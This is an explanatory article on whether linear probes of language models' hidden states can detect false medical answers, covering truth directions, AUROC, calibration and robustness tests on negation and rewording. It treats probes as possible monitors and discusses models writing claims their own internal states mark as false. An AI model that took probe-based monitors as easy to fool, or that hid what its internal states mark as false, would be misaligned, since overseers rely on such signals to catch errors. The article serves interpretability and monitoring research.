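# Do a language model's internal representations of truth predict the quality of its medical answers?

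## What internal truth representations and answer quality are

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and a simple classifier trained on those numbers can often distinguish true statements in the text from false ones. Researchers call the pattern that the classifier detects an internal representation of truth. Answer quality is how accurate, complete and usable the finished reply is by some stated measure. Much of the research on whether these representations predict answer quality concerns medicine, where an error in a fluent answer can injure someone.

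One such mistake concerns a hypothetical two-year-old girl who weighs 10 kg, has kidney and liver failure, is on continuous dialysis and needs the antibiotic meropenem. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) put her case to six free chatbots between July and September 2025. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude correctly adjusted the dialysis flow to her body size and worked through standard equations for clearance and half-life, but then recommended 320–400 mg a day. The consensus in the literature is 80–120 mg per kilogram a day, or 800–1,200 mg for this child. Claude also restated its dose as 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct conversion. A hurried reader could miss both errors because most of the pharmacology was competent.

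Claude's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it writes, might have marked the dose as false, and a monitor reading them could then have raised an alarm. They might have carried no information about the right dose. Or they might have marked the wrong dose as true, and a monitor would then have endorsed it. Nobody outside Anthropic can check which of these happened, because the company does not release Claude's hidden states, so researchers study whether hidden states reveal errors in models that anyone can download.

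### Hidden states, probes and two ways of scoring them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates every token's vector in turn. In most current chatbots, each update draws on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Researchers usually read the hidden state at the end of a statement or question, because the model has processed the whole text only at that point.

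A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products; a high total counts as "true". To find the weights, researchers feed the model statements whose truth they know, record the hidden states, and fit the probe to the labels, without changing the model. They then test the probe on statements they held back. Each hidden state is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. If true statements tend to lie on one side of that space and false ones on the other, the direction from the false side to the true side is the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. The name comes from the researchers' labels, so they need separate checks to find out whether truth is really the property that varies along that direction.

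The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe scores three right answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0.

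Calibration is how closely the stated probability of being correct matches the observed share of correct answers. If a probe gives ten answers a probability of 0.9 and nine of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only six are right, it overstates the probability by 0.3. Calibration can change while AUROC stays the same. Halving every score in the example above would halve each answer's stated probability of being correct but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

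Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on medical exam answers and obtained AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 on new questions in textbook prose. But across four models and four styles of wording, the average gap between the probes' probabilities and observed correctness was 0.34, while researchers conventionally want less than 0.05. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff between right and wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose and 0.04 for the same content in casual internet style. A hospital that used one alarm threshold for both styles would get very different alarms from the same medical claims.

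### Where the idea came from

A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and one rewarded for replies that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. These concerns motivated early work such as *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which looked for knowledge in models' internal representations separately from their outputs. The method paired each yes-or-no question with both possible answers and, without using the correct answers, searched for a direction in the model's internal representations along which the two received opposite and confident scores. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this direction gave the correct answer 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs.

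Burns and colleagues got a more suggestive result when they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the internal direction did not fall. However, some of the ten datasets contained questions about the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news item, so "truth" here often meant the correct label for a text and had little to do with facts about the world.

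In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote or collected 6,084 factual statements, labelled true or false, on six topics including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small non-linear network on a model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b, both with about 7 billion parameters. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, after giving it a few worked examples, was little better than chance. The classifier did worse in a test closer to clinical use, where the text to be checked is the model's own. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, its accuracy was 64% at best with the standard cutoff, and 71% after they adjusted the cutoff on part of the data.

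Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model can write a sentence its own hidden states mark as false mainly because it produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it leaves few true endings. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. They add that a single false ending can be more likely than any one of many true endings, and that models often pick words partly at random.

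The idea that language models represent the truth of factual statements along a single linear direction comes mainly from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The paper used only plain, uncontroversial sentences ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, linear probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. The two kinds of statement seem to have little in common apart from being true or false. However, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that tests on such simple sentences cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

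Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, published the same year, failed on statements containing the word "not". Two papers from 2025 raised further objections. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* argues that truthfulness representations rest on superficial resemblance, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge. The method is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, adapts the classifier to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and choosing the one with the highest score.

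### Two questions about the signal

"Does the internal signal predict better answers?" can mean two things. The within-model question is whether the signal distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The between-model question is whether models with higher representation quality, meaning hidden states that separate true from false statements more cleanly on unseen data, give better answers than other models. The invented figures below show that answering one question does not answer the other.

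| Invented model | Representation quality (AUROC on test statements) | AUROC for the model's own right and wrong answers | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 60% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 75% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 60% |
| D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80% |
| E | 0.80 | 0.50 | 70% |
| F | 0.70 | 0.50 | 60% |

For models A, B and C, internal truth representations predict answer quality within each model but not between models. The probe ranks each model's correct answers above its incorrect ones well above chance, but A, which has the clearest representation, gets the same exam score as C, which has the least clear. Models D, E and F show the opposite pattern. Those with clearer representations score better, but the probe cannot distinguish any one model's mistakes from its correct answers. This could happen if each model simply wrote whichever option its hidden states placed furthest towards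 "true". Its mistakes would then be the claims that its hidden states had misplaced, so the probe would score them like correct answers.

The two questions also have different uses. If the answer to the within-model question is yes, that would justify adding a warning about possibly wrong answers to an assistant that a clinic already runs. A yes to the between-model question would help someone choose among models or give a developer a reason to improve representations.

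The between-model question is harder to test. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the AUROC rose from 0.73 in the smallest model to 0.80 in the largest, but larger models usually also know more medicine, and four models are too few to separate the two explanations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect fabricated names, dates and citations. A probe on one model worked nearly as well on text written by another, typically losing 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. A good part of what a probe detects is therefore available to any capable model that reads the text, so a high AUROC doesn't necessarily reflect information available only to the model that wrote it.

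### True, represented as true, confident, useful

Whether a statement is true depends on the world or, in medicine, on the best evidence about it. The HIV drug rilpivirine needs a four-hour gap from antacids, according to the clinical guidelines cited in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*. One chatbot in that study said two hours, which was false regardless of the model's internal representations.

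A language model represents a statement as true when its hidden state lies on the side where true statements usually lie. The model can represent a false statement as true, or a true one as false. For example, one exam question that Mishra and colleagues used describes a 62-year-old with worsening pain in the finger joints, whose diagnosis is osteoarthritis. One wrong answer, in a patient's wording, was that the immune system was attacking the cartilage, which would suit rheumatoid arthritis. The probe on Llama-3-8B gave this answer a correctness score of 1.000. Saying that the model represented the answer as true is a weaker claim than saying that it "believed" the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, acknowledges that researchers still debate whether language models have beliefs.

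Confidence is different again, and it takes several forms. One is the probability that a model assigns to a sentence, which depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability some 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Their classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90. Another form is P(True), the probability that the model gives to "yes" or "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. A third is verbal hedging. In the dosing study, Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its replies and ChatGPT in none, so neither model's hedging could distinguish its good doses from its bad ones.

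A reply can also be true, represented as true and confidently worded, yet omit information the patient needs. When asked how to manage a missed dose of Biktarvy, another HIV drug, ChatGPT advised taking it as soon as possible but left out the 18-hour window on which the decision depends. A probe that checks each sentence for falsehood would not detect this omission.

### Why medicine, and which models

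Researchers study this question in medicine partly because medical errors can cause serious harm. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, which evaluated models that are now several generations old, clinicians reported potentially life-threatening recommendations in 16% of their assessments of GPT-4 and 57% of those of Claude-2. Another reason is that medical licensing exams provide labeled answers. Each question has one correct option and several plausible wrong ones written by experts, so researchers can get true and false medical claims without hiring a panel of doctors.

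Grading only the chosen letter against an answer key misses errors in reasoning. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, a comparison on German exam questions, found that chatbots with high scores still sometimes gave plausible but incorrect explanations. The key itself can also be debatable. In one question from that study, about enlarged finger joints without redness or swelling, the keyed answer was rheumatoid arthritis. Two of the chatbots answered arthrosis, which commonly affects those joints but was not among the options. Because a good reply to a patient needs more than true sentences, some researchers grade long answers against a list of criteria written for each question.

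Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Mishra and colleagues used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and Obeso and colleagues used five with 7 to 70 billion. Outsiders can grade the answers of closed frontier models but cannot read their activations, so they cannot independently test either question on the systems that patients are most likely to consult. The results on open models do not yet support clinical use. On long answers to medical prompts, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.87. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine names, dates and citations, it caught about 65% of the fabricated ones.

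## Building a probe for truth

Building a linear probe involves choosing the statements, the prompt, the token and layer, the fitting method, and the facts to hold back for testing. A careless choice at any step can produce a probe that scores well for the wrong reason. The procedure also assumes that the hidden states contain a truth direction. It isn't obvious why they should, because a language model is trained only to predict the next token.

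### Why training might produce a truth direction

One explanation for why language models represent truth is that, in ordinary text, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and tests it on a toy transformer, a one-layer version of the type of network used in chatbots.

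Each training example had a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear classifier could distinguish true sequences from false ones in the model's hidden states only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute whenever the first was wrong.

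In this mechanism, the model adds its vectors for the subject and the attribute. If the attribute is the one it memorised for that subject, parts of the two vectors cancel and the sum is short; otherwise the sum stays long. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what is left of the short ones. As a result, the model's next prediction is more confident after a true statement than after a false one, and the hidden states for true and false statements become linearly separable.

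Larger models show some of the same behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of 2,913 news articles, annotators were about twice as likely as chance would predict to mark two events from the same article as not having happened. But a true sentence can report that something did not happen, so this measures false claims only indirectly.

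Ravfogel and colleagues think their mechanism is probably one of several. In their toy data, the "true" attribute is the one that usually appears with its subject. If large models work similarly, they would represent a widespread but outdated medical claim as true.

### Collecting statements and choosing a prompt

The cleanest training statements are short sentences that follow a template. Marks and Tegmark used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that true and false examples differed in little except their truth. True sentences are usually probable too, so they also wrote negated versions to separate truth from probability. For Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log of its probability was 0.85 for city statements but −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranked "France" as the most probable country.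 A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could therefore succeed by detecting probable text, which no longer works once the training set includes negations.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied the same approach to medicine. They took drugs and their uses from the DrugBank database and wrote sentences of the form "[drug] is (not) indicated for the treatment of [condition]". To mismatch a drug and a condition, they chose a condition that shared no words with the drug's listed uses, as in "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina" (zolpidem is a sleeping pill). This method is simple, but it can mislabel some statements. For example, "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" share no words, so a true sentence saying that a hypertension drug is indicated for high blood pressure could be labeled false.

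The alternative is to label the model's own answers. Researchers ask the model questions and use an answer key to mark each answer right or wrong. The right and wrong answers differ in more than truth, because wrong answers are more common on hard questions. However, this data better matches the clinical task of catching a model's own errors.

The prompt is the text around the statement. Marks and Tegmark used the statement alone, so that the model had no instruction to consider whether it was true. Burns and colleagues used about nine prompt wordings per dataset, which makes a probe less dependent on one phrasing. A probe meant to monitor a chatbot should also train on text that resembles the chatbot's conversations, because the surrounding words can change whether the probe classifies a statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad placed a false statement about a city inside a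 longer prompt that ended with a question. Their difference-of-means probe on Llama-3-8B scored the text 0.39 (false) at the full stop and 0.95 (true) at the question mark.

### Choosing the token and layer

Many hidden states carry no information about whether a statement is true. Those at "The city of", for example, come before the statement has made a claim. To locate the useful states, Marks and Tegmark ran the same model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada", each followed by a cue to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. They copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the label moved towards TRUE.

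The influential states lay over the city's name, over the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its label. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because states over the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" lay together whether or not they were true.

Longer replies often continue well past the claim that matters, so their final token can be a poor place to probe. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They defined the exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table shows how well probes at different tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones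 in two of the models.

| Token that the probe reads (AUROC) | Mistral-7b-instruct, trivia | Mistral-7b-instruct, maths | Llama-3-8b-instruct, trivia | Llama-3-8b-instruct, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Reading the probe at the exact answer instead of the last token helped in every case, by 0.02 to 0.18. At the end of the question, the model has not yet written an answer, so a probe there can only predict whether the model is likely to answer correctly. If the model gave two different doses on two attempts at the same question, the probe would score both the same, so its score could indicate that the question is hard but not that a particular dose is wrong.

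Finding the exact answer usually takes a second model. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to locate the answer tokens, with 96.62% accuracy, and kept only the examples where extraction succeeded. A treatment plan with several drugs and doses has no single exact answer, so probes for long replies score tokens throughout the text.

The best layer is usually in the middle or later part of the network. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer by comparing probes on validation data, which is separate from both the training and the test data. Choosing the layer with the best test score would make a probe look better than it is.

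### Fitting the direction

The simplest method is the difference of means:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true training statements, μ⁻ is the average for the false ones, and θ is the truth direction. To classify a new hidden state h, the probe computes a score:

s(h) = θ · (h − m), where m = (μ⁺ + μ⁻) / 2

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Since m is the midpoint between the two averages, a positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false".

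Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with a true mean of (2, 1) and a false mean of (0, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and m is (1, 1). If a new statement has the hidden state h = (1.6, 3), then h − m is (0.6, 2) and the score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 2 = 1.2, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second entry doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both means.

Ignoring that entry can be a mistake if the two entries vary together. Suppose that, among both true and false statements, a statement whose second entry is 1 above average for its group usually has a first entry 0.5 above average for its group. The new statement's second entry is 2 above average, so its first entry should be about 3 if the statement is true and about 1 if it is false. Its actual first entry is 1.6, which is closer to 1, so "false" is the better guess.

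Marks and Tegmark correct for this by replacing θ with C⁻¹θ. C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of entries varies together within the true and false groups, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. If each entry in the example has a variance of 1, the corrected direction is about (2.67, −1.33) and the score becomes −1.07. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, since C may be different for other topics.

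Logistic regression learns the weights by trial and adjustment. It converts a hidden state into a probability of being true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The vector w holds the weights, b is a constant that shifts the threshold, and e is about 2.718. Training looks for the w and b that minimise this loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum Σ runs over the n training statements, and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part of the loss is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part, called regularisation, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly the method discourages large weights.

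Regularisation matters because a hidden state can have more entries than there are training statements. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, while the training portion of the medical dataset from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad has 3,849 statements. With so few statements, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

Marks and Tegmark raise a different problem with logistic regression. If the hidden states also encode how common a drug's name is, along a direction that partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference. The probe may then classify statements well, but w no longer points from false to true, which matters if researchers want to move hidden states along the truth direction. In Marks and Tegmark's tests on new topics, difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter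 models, but less accurate for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Both methods need truth labels, which are hard to obtain where clinicians disagree. Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method from Burns and colleagues, needs only a "Yes" text and a "No" text for each question. They subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. A linear classifier gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true, and training minimises this loss over n questions:

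L = (1/n) Σ { [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]² }

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. It is zero when both answers get 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards 0. The loss is 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5), 1 for (0, 0) and 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1).

The pair (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01, so the method cannot determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so they still needed labels at the last step. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states averaged 83.7%, 12.5 percentage points higher than this method.

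A more basic weakness is that any feature with opposite values in the two texts can achieve a low loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that once the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. For example, if every prompt mentioned what the patient believed, the search might find a feature that tracks agreement with the patient.

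### Holding out whole facts

Splitting sentences at random can put the same fact in both the training and test sets. If "Zolpidem treats insomnia" is in the training set and "Zolpidem is a treatment for insomnia" is in the test set, a probe can classify the test sentence correctly just because its hidden state resembles one from training. The test score would then overstate how well the probe works on unfamiliar facts.

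Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put about 55% of their statements in a training set, 20% in a calibration set and 25% in a test set. They kept each drug-condition pair and its negation in the same set. The same drug can still appear in training with one condition and in testing with another, so a stricter split would keep all statements about a drug together. For exam questions, the equivalent is to keep all of a question's answer options and rewordings in the same set. Testing on a subject absent from the training set is stricter still, and many probes do much worse on such tests.

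### Adding a third answer

The statement at (1.6, 3) in the example above is not close to either average, but the probe must classify it as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that real probes do the same with statements a model has no information about, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", in which both names are invented. They also reject the assumptions that falsehood is the exact opposite of truth on a single axis, that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned, and that the signal is at the last token. Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), uses every token and classifies statements as true, false or neither.

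sAwMIL learns from labels for whole sentences, not individual tokens. It first fits a linear classifier for "true", assuming that at least one token in each true statement carries a signal of truth and that no token in any other statement does. It then selects the highest-scoring tokens from the true statements, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Next, it fits a new linear classifier to separate those tokens from all the others. The same steps produce classifiers for "false" and "neither", and a final calculation converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

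A method called conformal prediction then decides when the probe should abstain. For each calibration statement, it measures how poorly the correct label fits:

a = (1 − (p_label − p_rival)) / 2

Here p_label is the probability of the label being tested, and p_rival is the highest probability among the other labels. For a new statement, the method computes the value of a for each label and rejects the label if at most about 10% of calibration statements had an equal or higher value.

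Suppose a new statement gets probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The corresponding values of a are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. If 30% of calibration statements reach 0.25 but only 5% reach 0.75, "true" is the only label left. The probe abstains unless exactly one label remains. On average, the remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time, but only if new statements resemble the calibration statements. The wording changes that Mishra and colleagues studied would break that condition.

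Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested these methods on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On the medical statements, sAwMIL averaged 0.79. When they left out the statements on which it abstained, it scored between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model. Difference of means at the last token, with abstentions counted as "neither", scored between 0.48 and 0.60. Asking the models directly in a multiple-choice question scored between 0.02 and 0.52. The probe scores come from each probe's best layer, which inflates them somewhat.

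The comparison also favours sAwMIL because it was trained on examples of "neither" and difference of means was not. A classifier trained on all three classes but reading only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL in tests on last tokens, so much of the improvement probably comes from the third class. Reading every token helped more when the probes classified whole sentences with no marker for where the claim was complete. In that test, sAwMIL beat the last-token classifier in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

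Common probes can do worse than asking the model whether a statement is true. For the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, a difference-of-means probe scored 0.73 on city statements, while asking scored 0.82. On medical statements, the probe scored higher than asking for every model, but for this one the margin was only 0.54 to 0.52. A medical probe that hasn't been compared with asking may be no more useful than asking.

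A model that scores poorly when asked about statements may still have the knowledge. The base version of Mistral-7B, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0.02 when asked about the medical statements, yet sAwMIL reached 0.88 on its hidden states, the same as for the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B. Mistral may have struggled with the multiple-choice format rather than lacked knowledge of pharmacology. Extra medical training made little difference to the probe, which scored 0.87 and 0.88 on two medically trained Llama models and 0.87 on a general Llama chat model of the same size.

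Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and they conclude that models encode truth and falsehood separately. The invented names in every "neither" statement complicate this conclusion, because a probe could recognise those statements by their unfamiliar words. True and false statements both contain familiar names, and a signal for familiarity would make their directions less opposed even if truth lay on a single axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names need further validation as a stand-in for missing knowledge. Real drugs that rarely appear in training data, or treatments on which guidelines disagree, would make a harder test that is closer to clinical use.

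## Checking that the probe reads truth

A probe that scores well on held-out facts detects a property that usually accompanies the label "true". That property may be truth, but the words in true statements also tend to occur together, true statements are usually more probable as text, and whoever wrote the correct answers may have made them longer. To find out which property a probe detects, researchers remove the correlation between truth and one of the other properties, then test whether the probe still works. Mishra and colleagues ran most of these checks on medical answers.

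### The medical study

The study began with 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question came with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note and casual internet style. A textbook question about the "most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure" became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note.

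The researchers asked the model whether each answer was medically correct and applied a logistic regression probe to its hidden state at the end of the question. They trained the probe on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100, which gave 200 test answers per register, half of them correct. They then applied the probe, without retraining, to 500 questions from the medical subjects of a general exam benchmark (MMLU-medical), 500 from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), and 84 that members of the public had posted on Reddit.

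| Test set (AUROC) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook prose | 0.733 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.802 |
| Patient's message | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.707 | 0.731 |
| Casual internet style | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.699 |
| Clinical note | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.681 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.585 | 0.614 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| MedMCQA | 0.520 | 0.555 | 0.564 | 0.603 |
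| Real patients' questions | 0.542 | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.680 |

Each textbook score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06. The intervals for the smallest and largest models overlap, so 100 test questions are too few to rank these models with confidence.

### Shuffled labels

Some procedures produce good scores even when the probe has nothing to learn. To detect this, researchers randomly reassign the "correct" and "wrong" labels in the training data, train a new probe and test it against the real labels. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the procedure is inflating the scores.

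The shuffled probes of Mishra and colleagues averaged 0.488 across all layers, which is about chance. But the study's main register results use the best layer for each model and register, and the best shuffled probes averaged 0.54 to 0.58 depending on the register, with a maximum of 0.622. The best layer was chosen from 13 to 17 per model, and the highest of that many chance scores will usually be above 0.5. The real probes beat the best shuffled ones by about 0.24 on textbook prose but only about 0.05 on clinical notes. This comparison is rough, because the shuffled scores may come from a larger set of test answers.

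The shuffled-label check is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness rather than some spurious structure, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the text, including properties unrelated to medicine. For example, Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier given only the word count reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers. On the original MedQA options, where word count was almost useless (0.52), a newly trained probe averaged 0.653. Some signal therefore remains without the length difference, but 0.653 is well below the four-model average of 0.775 on textbook prose.

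### Negated statements

A probe that has learned only which words belong together will fail on negations. "Paris" and "France" occur together in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. The probe will score false negations above true ones, so its AUROC on negated statements will fall below 0.5.

Levinstein and Herrmann found this kind of failure when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA-30B. They trained the classifiers on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about companies and scientific facts. Five of the six did worse than chance. The classifiers still performed poorly when the training data also included the affirmative originals of the test statements and negations from the other topic. The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, the label-free method, on pairs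 of statements and their negations. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, so it found a consistent direction that did not represent truth.

How well a probe handles negation can depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 of 32, the probes classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly. At layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but a researcher who tested only affirmative statements would have no reason to choose a middle layer over layer 7. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation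 related to truth, while a direction that ignores negation accounted for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and after that the direction that ignores negation accounted for more.

This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read late layers. Their classifier was a non-linear network, which may have fitted peculiarities of affirmative sentences that a linear probe would miss. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* trained a new non-linear probe on negated statements and found no loss of AUROC, which supports the view that the fault lies in the trained classifier. The hidden states therefore contained the information, even if a classifier trained on affirmative statements could not use it.

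Many important medical truths are negative, such as that a drug is not indicated or did not cause a symptom. In one MedQA question, a patient with schizophrenia is producing breast milk, and the correct answer is that bromocriptine is unlikely to be the cause. The probe on Llama-3-8B gave that answer a correctness score of 0.000. Mishra and colleagues found a few such cases by reading the probe's most confident errors. They did not test a controlled set of negations, so it is unknown how often the problem occurs in medical answers.

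### Statements whose truth and likelihood diverge

Negations also help to separate truth from probability, because true negations are often improbable text. A stricter test uses only true statements to which the model assigns low probability and false statements to which it assigns high probability. A probe that detects probability would have an AUROC near 0 here, while one that detects truth would score about as well as before.

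Exam questions help partly to separate truth from plausibility because their wrong options are plausible. These options were also a common source of confident errors for the probe on Llama-3-8B, accounting for five of the eight errors that Mishra and colleagues classified in each of the patient and casual registers. But the study did not match right and wrong answers on likelihood, so we can't tell how much of the AUROC on exam answers comes from plausibility.

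Even perfect matching would not separate "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann trace this problem to the labels. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and experts agree on most of those.

### Typos, rewording and the choice of layer

If the hidden states represent a fact, they should still separate the true version from the false one when the wording changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested this in ten models from four families. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated the sentences into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so that a low score would indicate a weaker signal in the hidden states and not just a mismatch between the probe's training text and the test text.

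To compare the changes on one scale, they measured how surprising each text was to the model. Perplexity is defined as:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

The sum is over the N tokens of the text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. Asking the model directly gave an AUROC that fell even faster. The decline was at least as steep for exam questions that the model normally answered correctly. Translation lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did, even though it barely raised perplexity. The non-linear probe's AUROC fell most steeply on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

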